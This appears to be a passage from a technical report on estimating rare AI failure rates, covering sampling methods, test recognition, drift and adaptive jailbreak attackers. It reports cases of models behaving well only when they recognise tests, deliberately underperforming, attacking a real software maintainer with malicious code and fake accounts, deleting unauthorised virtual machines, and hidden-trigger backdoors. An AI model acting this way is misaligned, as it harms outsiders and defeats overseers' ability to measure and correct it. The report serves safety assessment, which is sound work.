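Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per query, which is too few to verify anything much below one in 10,000, and some of their most striking estimates are far lower. They had another model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 1.4 × 10⁻³ in the worst of 25 rewordings. Sampling can check figures as high as the second, and the researchers found that the rewordings they rated most dangerous produced harmful replies sooner. Nobody has checked the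 lower figure, but even if it is 100 times too low, the rewording still raised the risk a hundredfold.

Importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities that extreme-value forecasts need. Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30 percent of the estimates to predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining requests would be. The predictions were close, but they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could easily be in both groups. Entirely new requests would probably be harder to predict.

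### From single tokens to multilevel splitting

Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center had posed the general problem two years earlier. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), they called it low-probability estimation and studied a very simple form of it. They fed random strings of tokens to small models with one to four layers and counted a "failure" whenever the model's top choice for the next token was a specific target token. The model always picks its top choice, so only the inputs were random. They found the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

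Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the failure, with methods that don't search. Those methods fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate into its tail. Importance sampling did better, but Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other methods because a failure's probability can be easy to estimate even when an input that causes it is very hard to find. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number that nobody can work backward from. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate because every hash is about equally likely.

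Another approach, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common steps. If failures have a probability of 10⁻⁶, an assessor may be able to define six levels of increasing danger, such that one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on. The assessor starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 that come closest to failing, makes varied copies of them until there are 1,000 again, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the six shares:

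0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

This takes about 6,000 runs and, in the ideal case, gives a standard error of about 23 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that engineers have long used a version of this method, called subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail. The paper adapts it to language models.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Because words do not change gradually, it is hard to produce slightly varied copies of a text, so they vary the model's internal activity instead. They measure closeness to failure by how far the target token is behind the model's top choice. Some of the internal states may not correspond to any text a user could enter. They describe the result as diagnostic evidence,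 not as a way to certify that a model is safe.

Later work has brought splitting to larger models. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. The researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long replies, which waste computing power, from as few as 200 queries. Length is a convenient measure because it shows how close each reply came to the limit, but few kinds of misbehavior can be measured so simply.

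*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model at intervals, continues more copies of the partly written replies that seem to be heading toward a failure, and adjusts the weights to compensate. All the text comes from the original model, so the estimates don't depend on building a good altered model. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a budget of 1,024 samples, the estimates for three kinds of harm were off by 14 to 26 percent, while those from the method of Angell and colleagues were off by 31 to 129 percent. However, these failures weren't very rare, since an ordinary sample of 1,024 replies would have contained between about 3 and 39 of them. In a harder test, on a small story-writing model that failed about once in 80,000 stories, the best version of the new method made a modest gain, needing about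 half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

Splitting has a practical advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples, which raised the true probability more than sixfold. Reusing the splitting samples gave estimates within about 15 percent of the new value. Reusing samples from an altered model gave an estimate 58 percent too low, because the researchers had tuned that model to produce the original kind of failure.

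The lowest verified probabilities come from Yang and colleagues, who improved the search for an altered model. They estimated the chance that a given token appears anywhere in a passage of up to 50 tokens, and used a shortcut to calculate the true values accurately down to 10⁻⁹. For probabilities below 10⁻⁷, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the work of preparing the altered model. On the smaller of their two models, 95 percent of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16, close to the tenfold uncertainty that chemical engineers accept in their estimates. But the appearance of a token is a much simpler event than a harmful plan, and the researchers chose it because they could check the answer.

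### Scoring the estimates

Which method is best depends on how error is measured. Squared error, the usual choice, works badly when probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. Suppose one true probability is 10⁻³ and the estimate is 10 percent too high, while another is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 1,000 times too high. The first squared error is 10⁻⁸ and the second is about 10⁻¹², so the far more accurate estimate gets a penalty 10,000 times as large.

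Wu and Hilton instead use a score that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

score = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This score is zero for a perfect estimate and grows with the error in either direction, but faster for underestimates. It is also proper, meaning that an unsure forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of what they believe the true value could be, weighted by likelihood. However, it becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, and methods that search for failures often return zero because they find none. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true values before scoring them. An assessor with a real system could not do that, because they would not know the true values.

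Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores that stay finite at zero. A setting called α controls how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Ignoring the small correction that keeps the score finite, two of the settings give these penalties:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Wu and Hilton's score) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
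| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

With α at 1.5, overestimates and underestimates count equally. With α at 2, underestimates count for more, so a method that is always 100 times too high scores better than one that is always ten times too low. Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with the best of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, and the ranking depended on α. Splitting won or tied when both kinds of error counted equally, but the extrapolation method won when underestimates counted for more, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest failures.

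It seems reasonable to penalize underestimates more heavily when the failure is a catastrophe. But an assessor should choose the weighting before seeing the results, since otherwise anyone could pick one that favors their preferred method. If a method scores best because it overestimates, multiplying its output by other cautious numbers also produces an implausibly high risk.

The reference values are uncertain too. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion runs behind Wu and Hilton's figures would contain only about four failures, so the reference value would have a standard error of nearly 50 percent. That error is tolerable when the estimates are often off by a factor of ten. For much rarer failures, the only checks are special cases with a known answer, like those of Yang and colleagues.

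### Long tasks and hidden triggers

Most of these methods assume that the test queries resemble real ones, that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst, that the grader is reliable, and that the output is short.

A developer with access to real conversations can largely meet the first, though the published studies did not try to. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated deployment from the same batch of machine-written text, and they leave open what happens when users change their queries in response to the model. Eshra and colleagues turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and the same model can have quite different failure probabilities depending on how they do so. They say their figures do not estimate how common a failure is in use. A more relevant test would apply importance sampling to replayed conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation.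 Drawing 500 samples for each of 1,000 conversations would take 500,000 replies, fewer than the 700,000 conversations in OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4.

As with direct counts, the grader's false alarms limit how low any estimate can go. A rate of one false alarm per 100,000 replies would hide any failure much rarer than 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events that a computer can recognize exactly. Some agent failures, such as deleting a protected file or sending data to an outside address, are almost as easy to recognize, so false alarms may be less of a problem for them than for harmful text.

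Output length is the greater obstacle for agents. In importance sampling, a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by 5 percent, in either direction and independently of the others, the weights after 50 tokens typically vary by a factor of about 1.4. After 50,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce in a long task, they vary by a factor of about 70,000. One or two runs would then determine the whole estimate. Yang and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty. They have agents in mind, but their longest test was 50 tokens.

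Splitting seems more promising for agents because it can use the original model throughout. Unlike a chatbot test, it requires a way to copy the agent's whole environment partway through a task and a measure of how close the agent is to failing. Copying the environment is possible with a simulated computer but not with a live website. To show why closeness is hard to measure, Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. The deletion is easy to recognize afterward, but there is no obvious sign beforehand that the agent is halfway there. They suggest identifying a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and searching for that first. This could work for failures that someone has already imagined in detail.

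Elicitation probabilities can also be defined for agents, as the chance that a run of a given task ends in failure. A developer could run each of 1,000 tasks 100 times and extrapolate from the worst ones. That would take 100,000 runs, about as many as in OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks. But with 100 runs per task, the smallest nonzero probability the developer could measure for any task would be 1 percent, so the method would work only if some tasks were already fairly dangerous.

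The extrapolation fails if a hidden trigger causes the misbehavior. Suppose a model always misbehaves when a query contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one query in ten million, and never misbehaves otherwise. A test of 1,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of including the phrase. Without it, all the elicitation probabilities are practically zero, and extrapolating from them cannot predict that the phrase raises the probability to 100 percent. A service with a billion queries a day would have 100 failures a day. Importance sampling over replies to the test queries would not help either, because the test queries don't contain the rare phrase. An attacker who knew the phrase could use it as often as they liked.

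Wu and Hilton had a similar case in mind, a model that tries to detect whether it is being tested and behaves well only when it is. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include, with some probability, anything the model could possibly meet in use. An estimate above zero would be a warning that some input triggers a catastrophe. It would not be a failure frequency, because the range of inputs would no longer match what users send. A method that has to find the trigger before counting it might still return zero, so Wu and Hilton want methods that use the model's internal activity instead. So far, researchers have tested those only on models with up to four layers.

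## Adjusting for tests that differ from use and for change over time

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, every test-based estimate of how often it misbehaves would be too low. Even if the model behaves the same in tests and in use, an accurate estimate goes out of date when people start using the model differently or its developer changes it. An assessor can check whether tests resemble use by comparing the two over the same period, and whether use has changed by comparing real use in different periods.

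### How easily models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To measure how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from use, Williams and colleagues asked a fresh copy of it to classify finished transcripts. Across six groups of conventional tests, the copy labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts as tests. It also labeled 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of conversations from deployment simulation as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

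Suppose a model used the same clues, misbehaved at rate r when it judged a situation to be real use, and never misbehaved otherwise. Its failure rate in real use would be 94.6 percent of r. Replayed conversations would give nearly the same rate, 94.9 percent of r. Conventional tests would give at most 1.1 percent of r, so they would understate the real rate by a factor of at least 85.

That is a worst case, because the detector was asked directly whether each transcript was a test, and a model working on a task may never raise that question. In tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that a developer would reject, the detector recognized 99.99 percent of transcripts as tests, but GPT-5.2 had written about a possible alignment test in only 26.8 percent of them. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2 percent of tests for reward hacking, or cheating to get a better score, and in 0.018 percent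 of real conversations. Because a model may not write down everything that influences it, the share of scheming tests in which recognition could have affected its behavior is somewhere between about a quarter and nearly all.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

Recognition alone doesn't make a test inaccurate. If a model recognizes a share a of the test runs, fails at rate r₁ in those runs and fails at rate r₀ in the rest, then

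test rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

If r₁ and r₀ are equal, the test is accurate even when the model recognizes every run. If r₁ is zero, r₀ is the test rate divided by 1 − a, so r₀ is twice the test rate when the model recognizes half the runs and ten times the test rate when it recognizes 90 percent.

An assessor can't find r₁ and r₀ just by sorting transcripts, because a scenario that looks artificial may also give the model less reason to misbehave. Finding them requires changing what the model believes while holding everything else constant. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI recall that the company's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that OpenAI found this had a causal effect on how often it misbehaved.

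The effect doesn't always go in the reassuring direction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about graders, rewards or oversight that the task description doesn't mention. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment. Between a late stage of training and the released version of o3, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of runs, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Over the same interval, in a test that pushed the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its metagaming.

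A model can also recognize an alignment test but misjudge what the testers want, for example by concluding that they reward obedience to a dangerous instruction. In that case r₁ could be higher than r₀, and a correction factor taken from another test would make the estimate less accurate.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model access to the real internet, and the model ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer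 into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

Nine out of 43 is a failure rate of 21 percent, but AISI deliberately tested under permissive conditions that few customers share. Another apparent reason to discount the rate was that Mythos 5, in its reasoning, had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it attacked because it believed that, it should attack less often when it knows that its target is real.

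Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident for AISI. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits to it, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access answered its commands.

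After about four edits, Mythos 5's answers to a separate question usually stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model still attacked, including in all 25 runs with the full 16 edits. By the rule of three, that result implies an attack rate of at least 88 percent in that situation. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

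A run counted as an attack even if the model only prepared for one, and the replays cover a single incident. Still, the replays make it hard to dismiss the original failures on the grounds that the model thought its target was simulated.

The model's reasons for that belief were also poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers use such assistants. About 12 percent treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although it was 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, an assessor should not exclude failures in which the model claimed to be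 in a simulation, because the plan to attack may have led the model to make that claim.

Models can also mistake real use for a simulation because their instructions are incorrect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Models sometimes believe they are in a simulation during ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 percent for simulation awareness in the company's internal use.

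### What a falling rate means

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
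| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope. But the newer Claude models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the decline to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos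 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The formula above can narrow the disagreement. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognizes a test, but is otherwise as dangerous as Mythos 5, which attacked in 60 percent of runs. It would then have to recognize 99.5 percent of the runs for its overall rate to be 0.3 percent. If it recognized 90 percent, its rate in the remaining runs would be about 3 percent. Because the 0.3 percent comes from a single attack in 300 runs, a cautious assessor would use the upper confidence bound of 1.6 percent. With 90 percent recognition, that gives a rate of 16 percent in the remaining runs, still about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate. Some improvement therefore seems likely unless the model recognized nearly every run, but its size is unclear. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the unrecognized ones are typical.

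For GPT-6 Astra, the bias may go the other way. It wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model may behave worse than usual if it thinks nothing around it is real, even though suspecting a test of its alignment may make it behave better. Astra's 32 percent attack rate could therefore be higher than its rate would be on the real internet.

A decline in stated awareness of being tested is not necessarily good news. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found statements of this awareness in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Sol may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less.

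The most reliable remedy is to make the test harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding assistants sabotage safety research, using runs that the models could not reliably tell from real deployment. It found no confirmed sabotage in four models. This is better evidence than a clean result on a test that every model recognizes, though its sample size limits it in the same way.

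An assessor can also check whether a change seen in a test shows up in use. OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions a user would strongly object to. When the company monitored Sol's real work, it found an increase of similar size. A model's awareness that it is being tested is unlikely to explain a change that also appears in use.

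### Where change comes from

A failure frequency has two parts, exposure and the failure rate, and both can change. A developer can easily track exposure by counting turns or agent-hours. The failure rate can change for more reasons than exposure can.

New models cause some of the largest changes, which can go in either direction. Williams and colleagues found hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Extending the proportional rise between the first two models would have given a forecast of about 127 for GPT-5.2, roughly seven times the measured rate.

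System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or business gives a model, can also change the rate. OpenAI observed that Sol's severe misbehavior was more pronounced when the system prompt emphasized persistence. In one case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking, killed their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. A business whose system prompt tells the model never to give up may therefore see a higher failure rate than OpenAI measured.

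Users change too, even leaving aside those who deliberately attack the model. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, outside tools and seasonal habits among the causes, as well as privacy rules that alter which conversations a developer may sample. Suppose that a model fails 100 times per 100,000 turns in coding and 10 times in other conversations. If coding makes up 10 percent of use, the overall rate is

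0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 per 100,000.

If coding grows to 40 percent, the rate rises to 46 per 100,000, although the model is no worse at anything.

Growing autonomy has a similar effect, because tasks get longer and people who trust an agent stop checking its work. If a user who reviews every command catches nine out of ten bad ones, ending the reviews makes harmful failures ten times as common. The agent might attempt bad commands at the same rate as before, so a test that counts only attempts would miss the increase.

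Williams and colleagues compared how much failure rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. The median variation was larger within deployments, but for the categories that varied most, above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger. So for a typical failure, the measurement date seems to matter at least as much as the model version, while the biggest jumps tend to come with new models.

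This finding is tentative. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so changes in what users asked for explain only part of the variation. Some of it may also be chance. In a weekly sample of 20,000 turns, a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear twice on average, so a chance rise from one case to four would look like a fourfold increase in the failure rate.

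### A frequency that doubles every three months

An estimate that was correct in January can be badly wrong for the year as a whole. Let f₀ be the yearly frequency at the start, and suppose it doubles k times during the year at a steady pace. The expected number of failures is the area under the curve:

failures in the year = f₀ × (2ᵏ − 1) / (k × ln 2).

If the frequency doubles every three months, k is 4 and the result is 15 / 2.77, or about 5.4, times f₀. An assessor who started from 10 failures a year should expect 54 over the year, about 29 in the last three months. By the end of the year, the frequency would be 160 a year.

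| Time to double | Failures in the year, compared with the starting frequency | Frequency at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 1 × f₀ |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 × f₀ |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 4 × f₀ |
| 3 months | 5.4 | 16 × f₀ |

If the number of agent tasks and the failure rate per task both double every six months, the frequency of failures doubles every three months. Published failure rates show no such steady growth, and some have fallen sharply. The number of tasks is more likely to grow this way, since a company can add customers and agents quickly.

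The early signs would be easy to miss. In the first three months, the assessor should expect 3.6 failures instead of the 2.5 that the starting frequency implies. Even without growth, there is a 24 percent chance of seeing four or more. In the next three months, the expected number rises to 7.2, which would be hard to explain by chance, but the frequency will have quadrupled by the end of that period.

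### Keeping an estimate current

The easiest way to adjust for change over time is to use recent data, although Williams and colleagues note that a longer sampling period may give broader coverage and average out seasonal variation.

An estimate could also carry an expiry date. If the frequency doubles every d months and the assessor can accept an error of a factor F, the estimate lasts for

d × log₂ F months.

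If the quantity being estimated doubles every three months, an estimate that must stay within a factor of two lasts three months. One that may be off by a factor of ten, the usual uncertainty in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), lasts ten months. These figures assume that the estimate was exact at the start. If an estimate with the factor-of-two limit was already too low by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's forecasts, only a factor of 1.33 is left, and it lasts about five weeks instead of three months. These periods begin when the data are collected, so a slow review shortens the time the estimate can be used.

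Nobody knows the doubling time in advance, so an expiry date also needs monitoring for unexpected drift. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when a count exceeds its expected value by three standard deviations. For rare independent events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected count. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns. In a weekly sample of 100,000 turns, the alarm would sound at about 250 cases, a rise of 21 percent. Extremist content, at 4.6 per 100,000, would have to reach 12 cases, or 2.6 times its usual level. A sample of this size is nearly useless for detecting drift in a failure that happens once in a million turns.

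Monitoring all use instead of a sample helps detect rarer failures. OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. For failures that are still too rare to observe, an assessor can watch for the steps that lead up to them. For example, AISI's exercises recorded whether a model investigated an outsider or created a fake identity, as well as whether it delivered malicious code. If models began creating fake identities more often, the assessor would have reason to reconsider the estimate before an attack harmed anyone.

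After a known change, a developer doesn't need to wait for an alarm before measuring misbehavior again. If it rewrites a system prompt, for example, it can replay the same conversations under the old and new prompts and count the misbehavior in each before release, then repeat the count in live use.

Such comparisons need the same measuring method throughout, or at least some data measured with both the old and new methods. OpenAI changed its simulation software so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. Running the old and new software on the same conversations would have shown how much of any difference came from the software. When the grader changes, the new one can relabel old transcripts for the same purpose.

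### Changes that make old data irrelevant

Few changes make old data worthless for every purpose:

| Change | What the old data can still support |
|---|---|
| More people use the model in the same way | The old failure rate, multiplied by the new exposure |
| The mix of uses shifts | The old rate for each kind of use, with new weights |
| A new grader | A new count from the old transcripts |
| A new system prompt | A replay of old conversations, and a baseline for comparison |
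| A new model | The same, plus some prior evidence about the developer's methods |
| A new tool, permission or link between agents | Nothing about failures that depend on it |

The last row is the clearest case. Reweighting works only for kinds of use that already appear in the data. If agents could not send email last month, last month's record can't show how often they will email confidential files to the wrong person. Likewise, no one could have predicted the Hugging Face break-in from records of isolated agents. After such a change, an assessor has to treat the system as new, at least for the failures the change makes possible.

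A new model disrupts estimates of rare failures almost as much. For common failures, the old model's rate predicts the new one's fairly well, as the comparison with deployment simulation showed, but a record of no rare failures doesn't carry over to a new model. If the old model completed a million independent tasks without a catastrophe and its replacement has completed 10,000, also without one, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 per million to 300 per million. AISI's figures for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 200, so assuming that a successor behaves like its predecessor can greatly overestimate or underestimate the failure rate.

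## Handling attackers who adapt

Ordinary users run into a model's failures by accident, but attackers look for them. How often misuse succeeds depends on how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, what they learn from failed attempts and what they tell one another. A developer can test how its model responds to a fixed set of attacks, but the test doesn't measure any of these factors, all of which can change within days.

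Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether the statistics of software reliability could also work for security. They concluded that security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability theory relies on, because attackers abandon a line of attack once it seems exhausted and invent attacks that the system's owner never imagined.

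### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker wants one harmful answer, and each attempt has an independent probability p of getting it. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A safeguard that stops 99.9 percent of attempts has a p of 0.001, which gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 700 | 50% |
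| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

By the rule of three, a developer needs 3,000 trials without a failure to show that p is below 0.001. By the same calculation, if p is exactly 0.001, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts will probably succeed at least once.

Closing attackers' accounts helps, but less so if they can open new ones. If each failed attempt carries a 1 percent chance of losing the account, an attacker succeeds before losing it about 9 percent of the time. An attacker who can open new accounts needs about 32 of them for a 95 percent chance of success. That still takes around 3,000 attempts in total, so the bans make the attack more expensive without making any attempt less likely to work.

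A single value of p is also too simple, because models refuse some requests much more reliably than others. Suppose one model complies with each of 100 harmful requests 1 percent of the time, while another always complies with one of them and never with the other 99. Both have an average failure rate of 1 percent per attempt. After 1,000 attempts at each request, an attacker would have practically all 100 answers from the first model and one from the second.

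Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the probability varies between requests and use this to forecast larger attacks. If n attempts at each request succeed for a share s of the requests, then N attempts should succeed for about

1 − (1 − s) × (n / N)^α,

where α comes from the test data and is small when many requests are very hard to get answered. If 100 attempts succeed for 60 percent of requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should succeed for 84 percent. Assuming the same p for every request would give 99.99 percent.

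The method used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, though the introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. The researchers also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one automated attack did worse than another on single attempts but had overtaken it by the 15th, so a test with one attempt per request would have identified the wrong attack as more dangerous. The forecasts apply only to the attack, model, judge and mix of requests tested, and they treat attempts at the same request as independent.

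### Learning and sharing

Real attackers remember what failed. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone guessing passwords without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 0.1 percent chance of being right, but after 999 failures the next guess is certain to be right. A formula that treats the guesses as independent gives only a 63 percent chance of success after 1,000 guesses. The failed guesses also have value, because the attacker could sell the list of wrong passwords.

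Other habits push the success rate down over time. An attacker who tries the most promising ideas first has worse ones left after each failure. Littlewood and colleagues think the two tendencies might roughly cancel, but they call this a question for experiments. The formula also implies that success is eventually certain for any p above zero. They doubt that this always holds, because some systems might withstand unlimited effort.

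Attackers who share methods distort a frequency estimate more than attackers who learn on their own. Suppose 10,000 people each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 0.0001 probability of success. About ten people will succeed at least once. If someone then publishes a method that works half the time and everyone uses it, about 9,990 people will succeed, a thousandfold increase with the same model and the same number of attempts. If only one person in 100 uses it, about 110 will succeed.

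A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Developers can fix a published flaw, and OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found earlier. But nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. A yearly average would not accurately describe either the quiet months or the days between a jailbreak's publication and its repair.

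### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts had a similar argument after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for terrorism. A common formula was

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 works on terrorism risk and found that the field still defines risk by threat, vulnerability, and consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does.

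Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticizes the formula for ignoring correlations between its factors, producing risks that can't be properly added together, and relying on subjective and ambiguous inputs. Cox's main complaint is that analysts assign probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions instead of working out how the opponent would respond to each defense.

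*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how estimates of attack likelihood can go wrong when attackers respond to them. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker, knowing the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker knew it. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true.

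Keeping the analysis secret would not solve the problem, because past data can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent this record of successful attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both groups. A has the higher success rate in the bottom row only because skilled attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defenses against A, and if this drives skilled attackers to B, more attacks will succeed. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it compares its safeguards by the share of attempts that get through.

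In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker goes by the odds and picks B, guarding B alone saves 540,000 lives on average and guarding both saves 480,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Guarding both now saves 576,000 lives on average, while guarding B alone still saves 540,000. The best defense depends on what the attacker can find out, which the formula leaves out. Brown and Cox propose that the defender consider every probability that the attacker's information could produce, and choose the defense whose worst expected loss is smallest.

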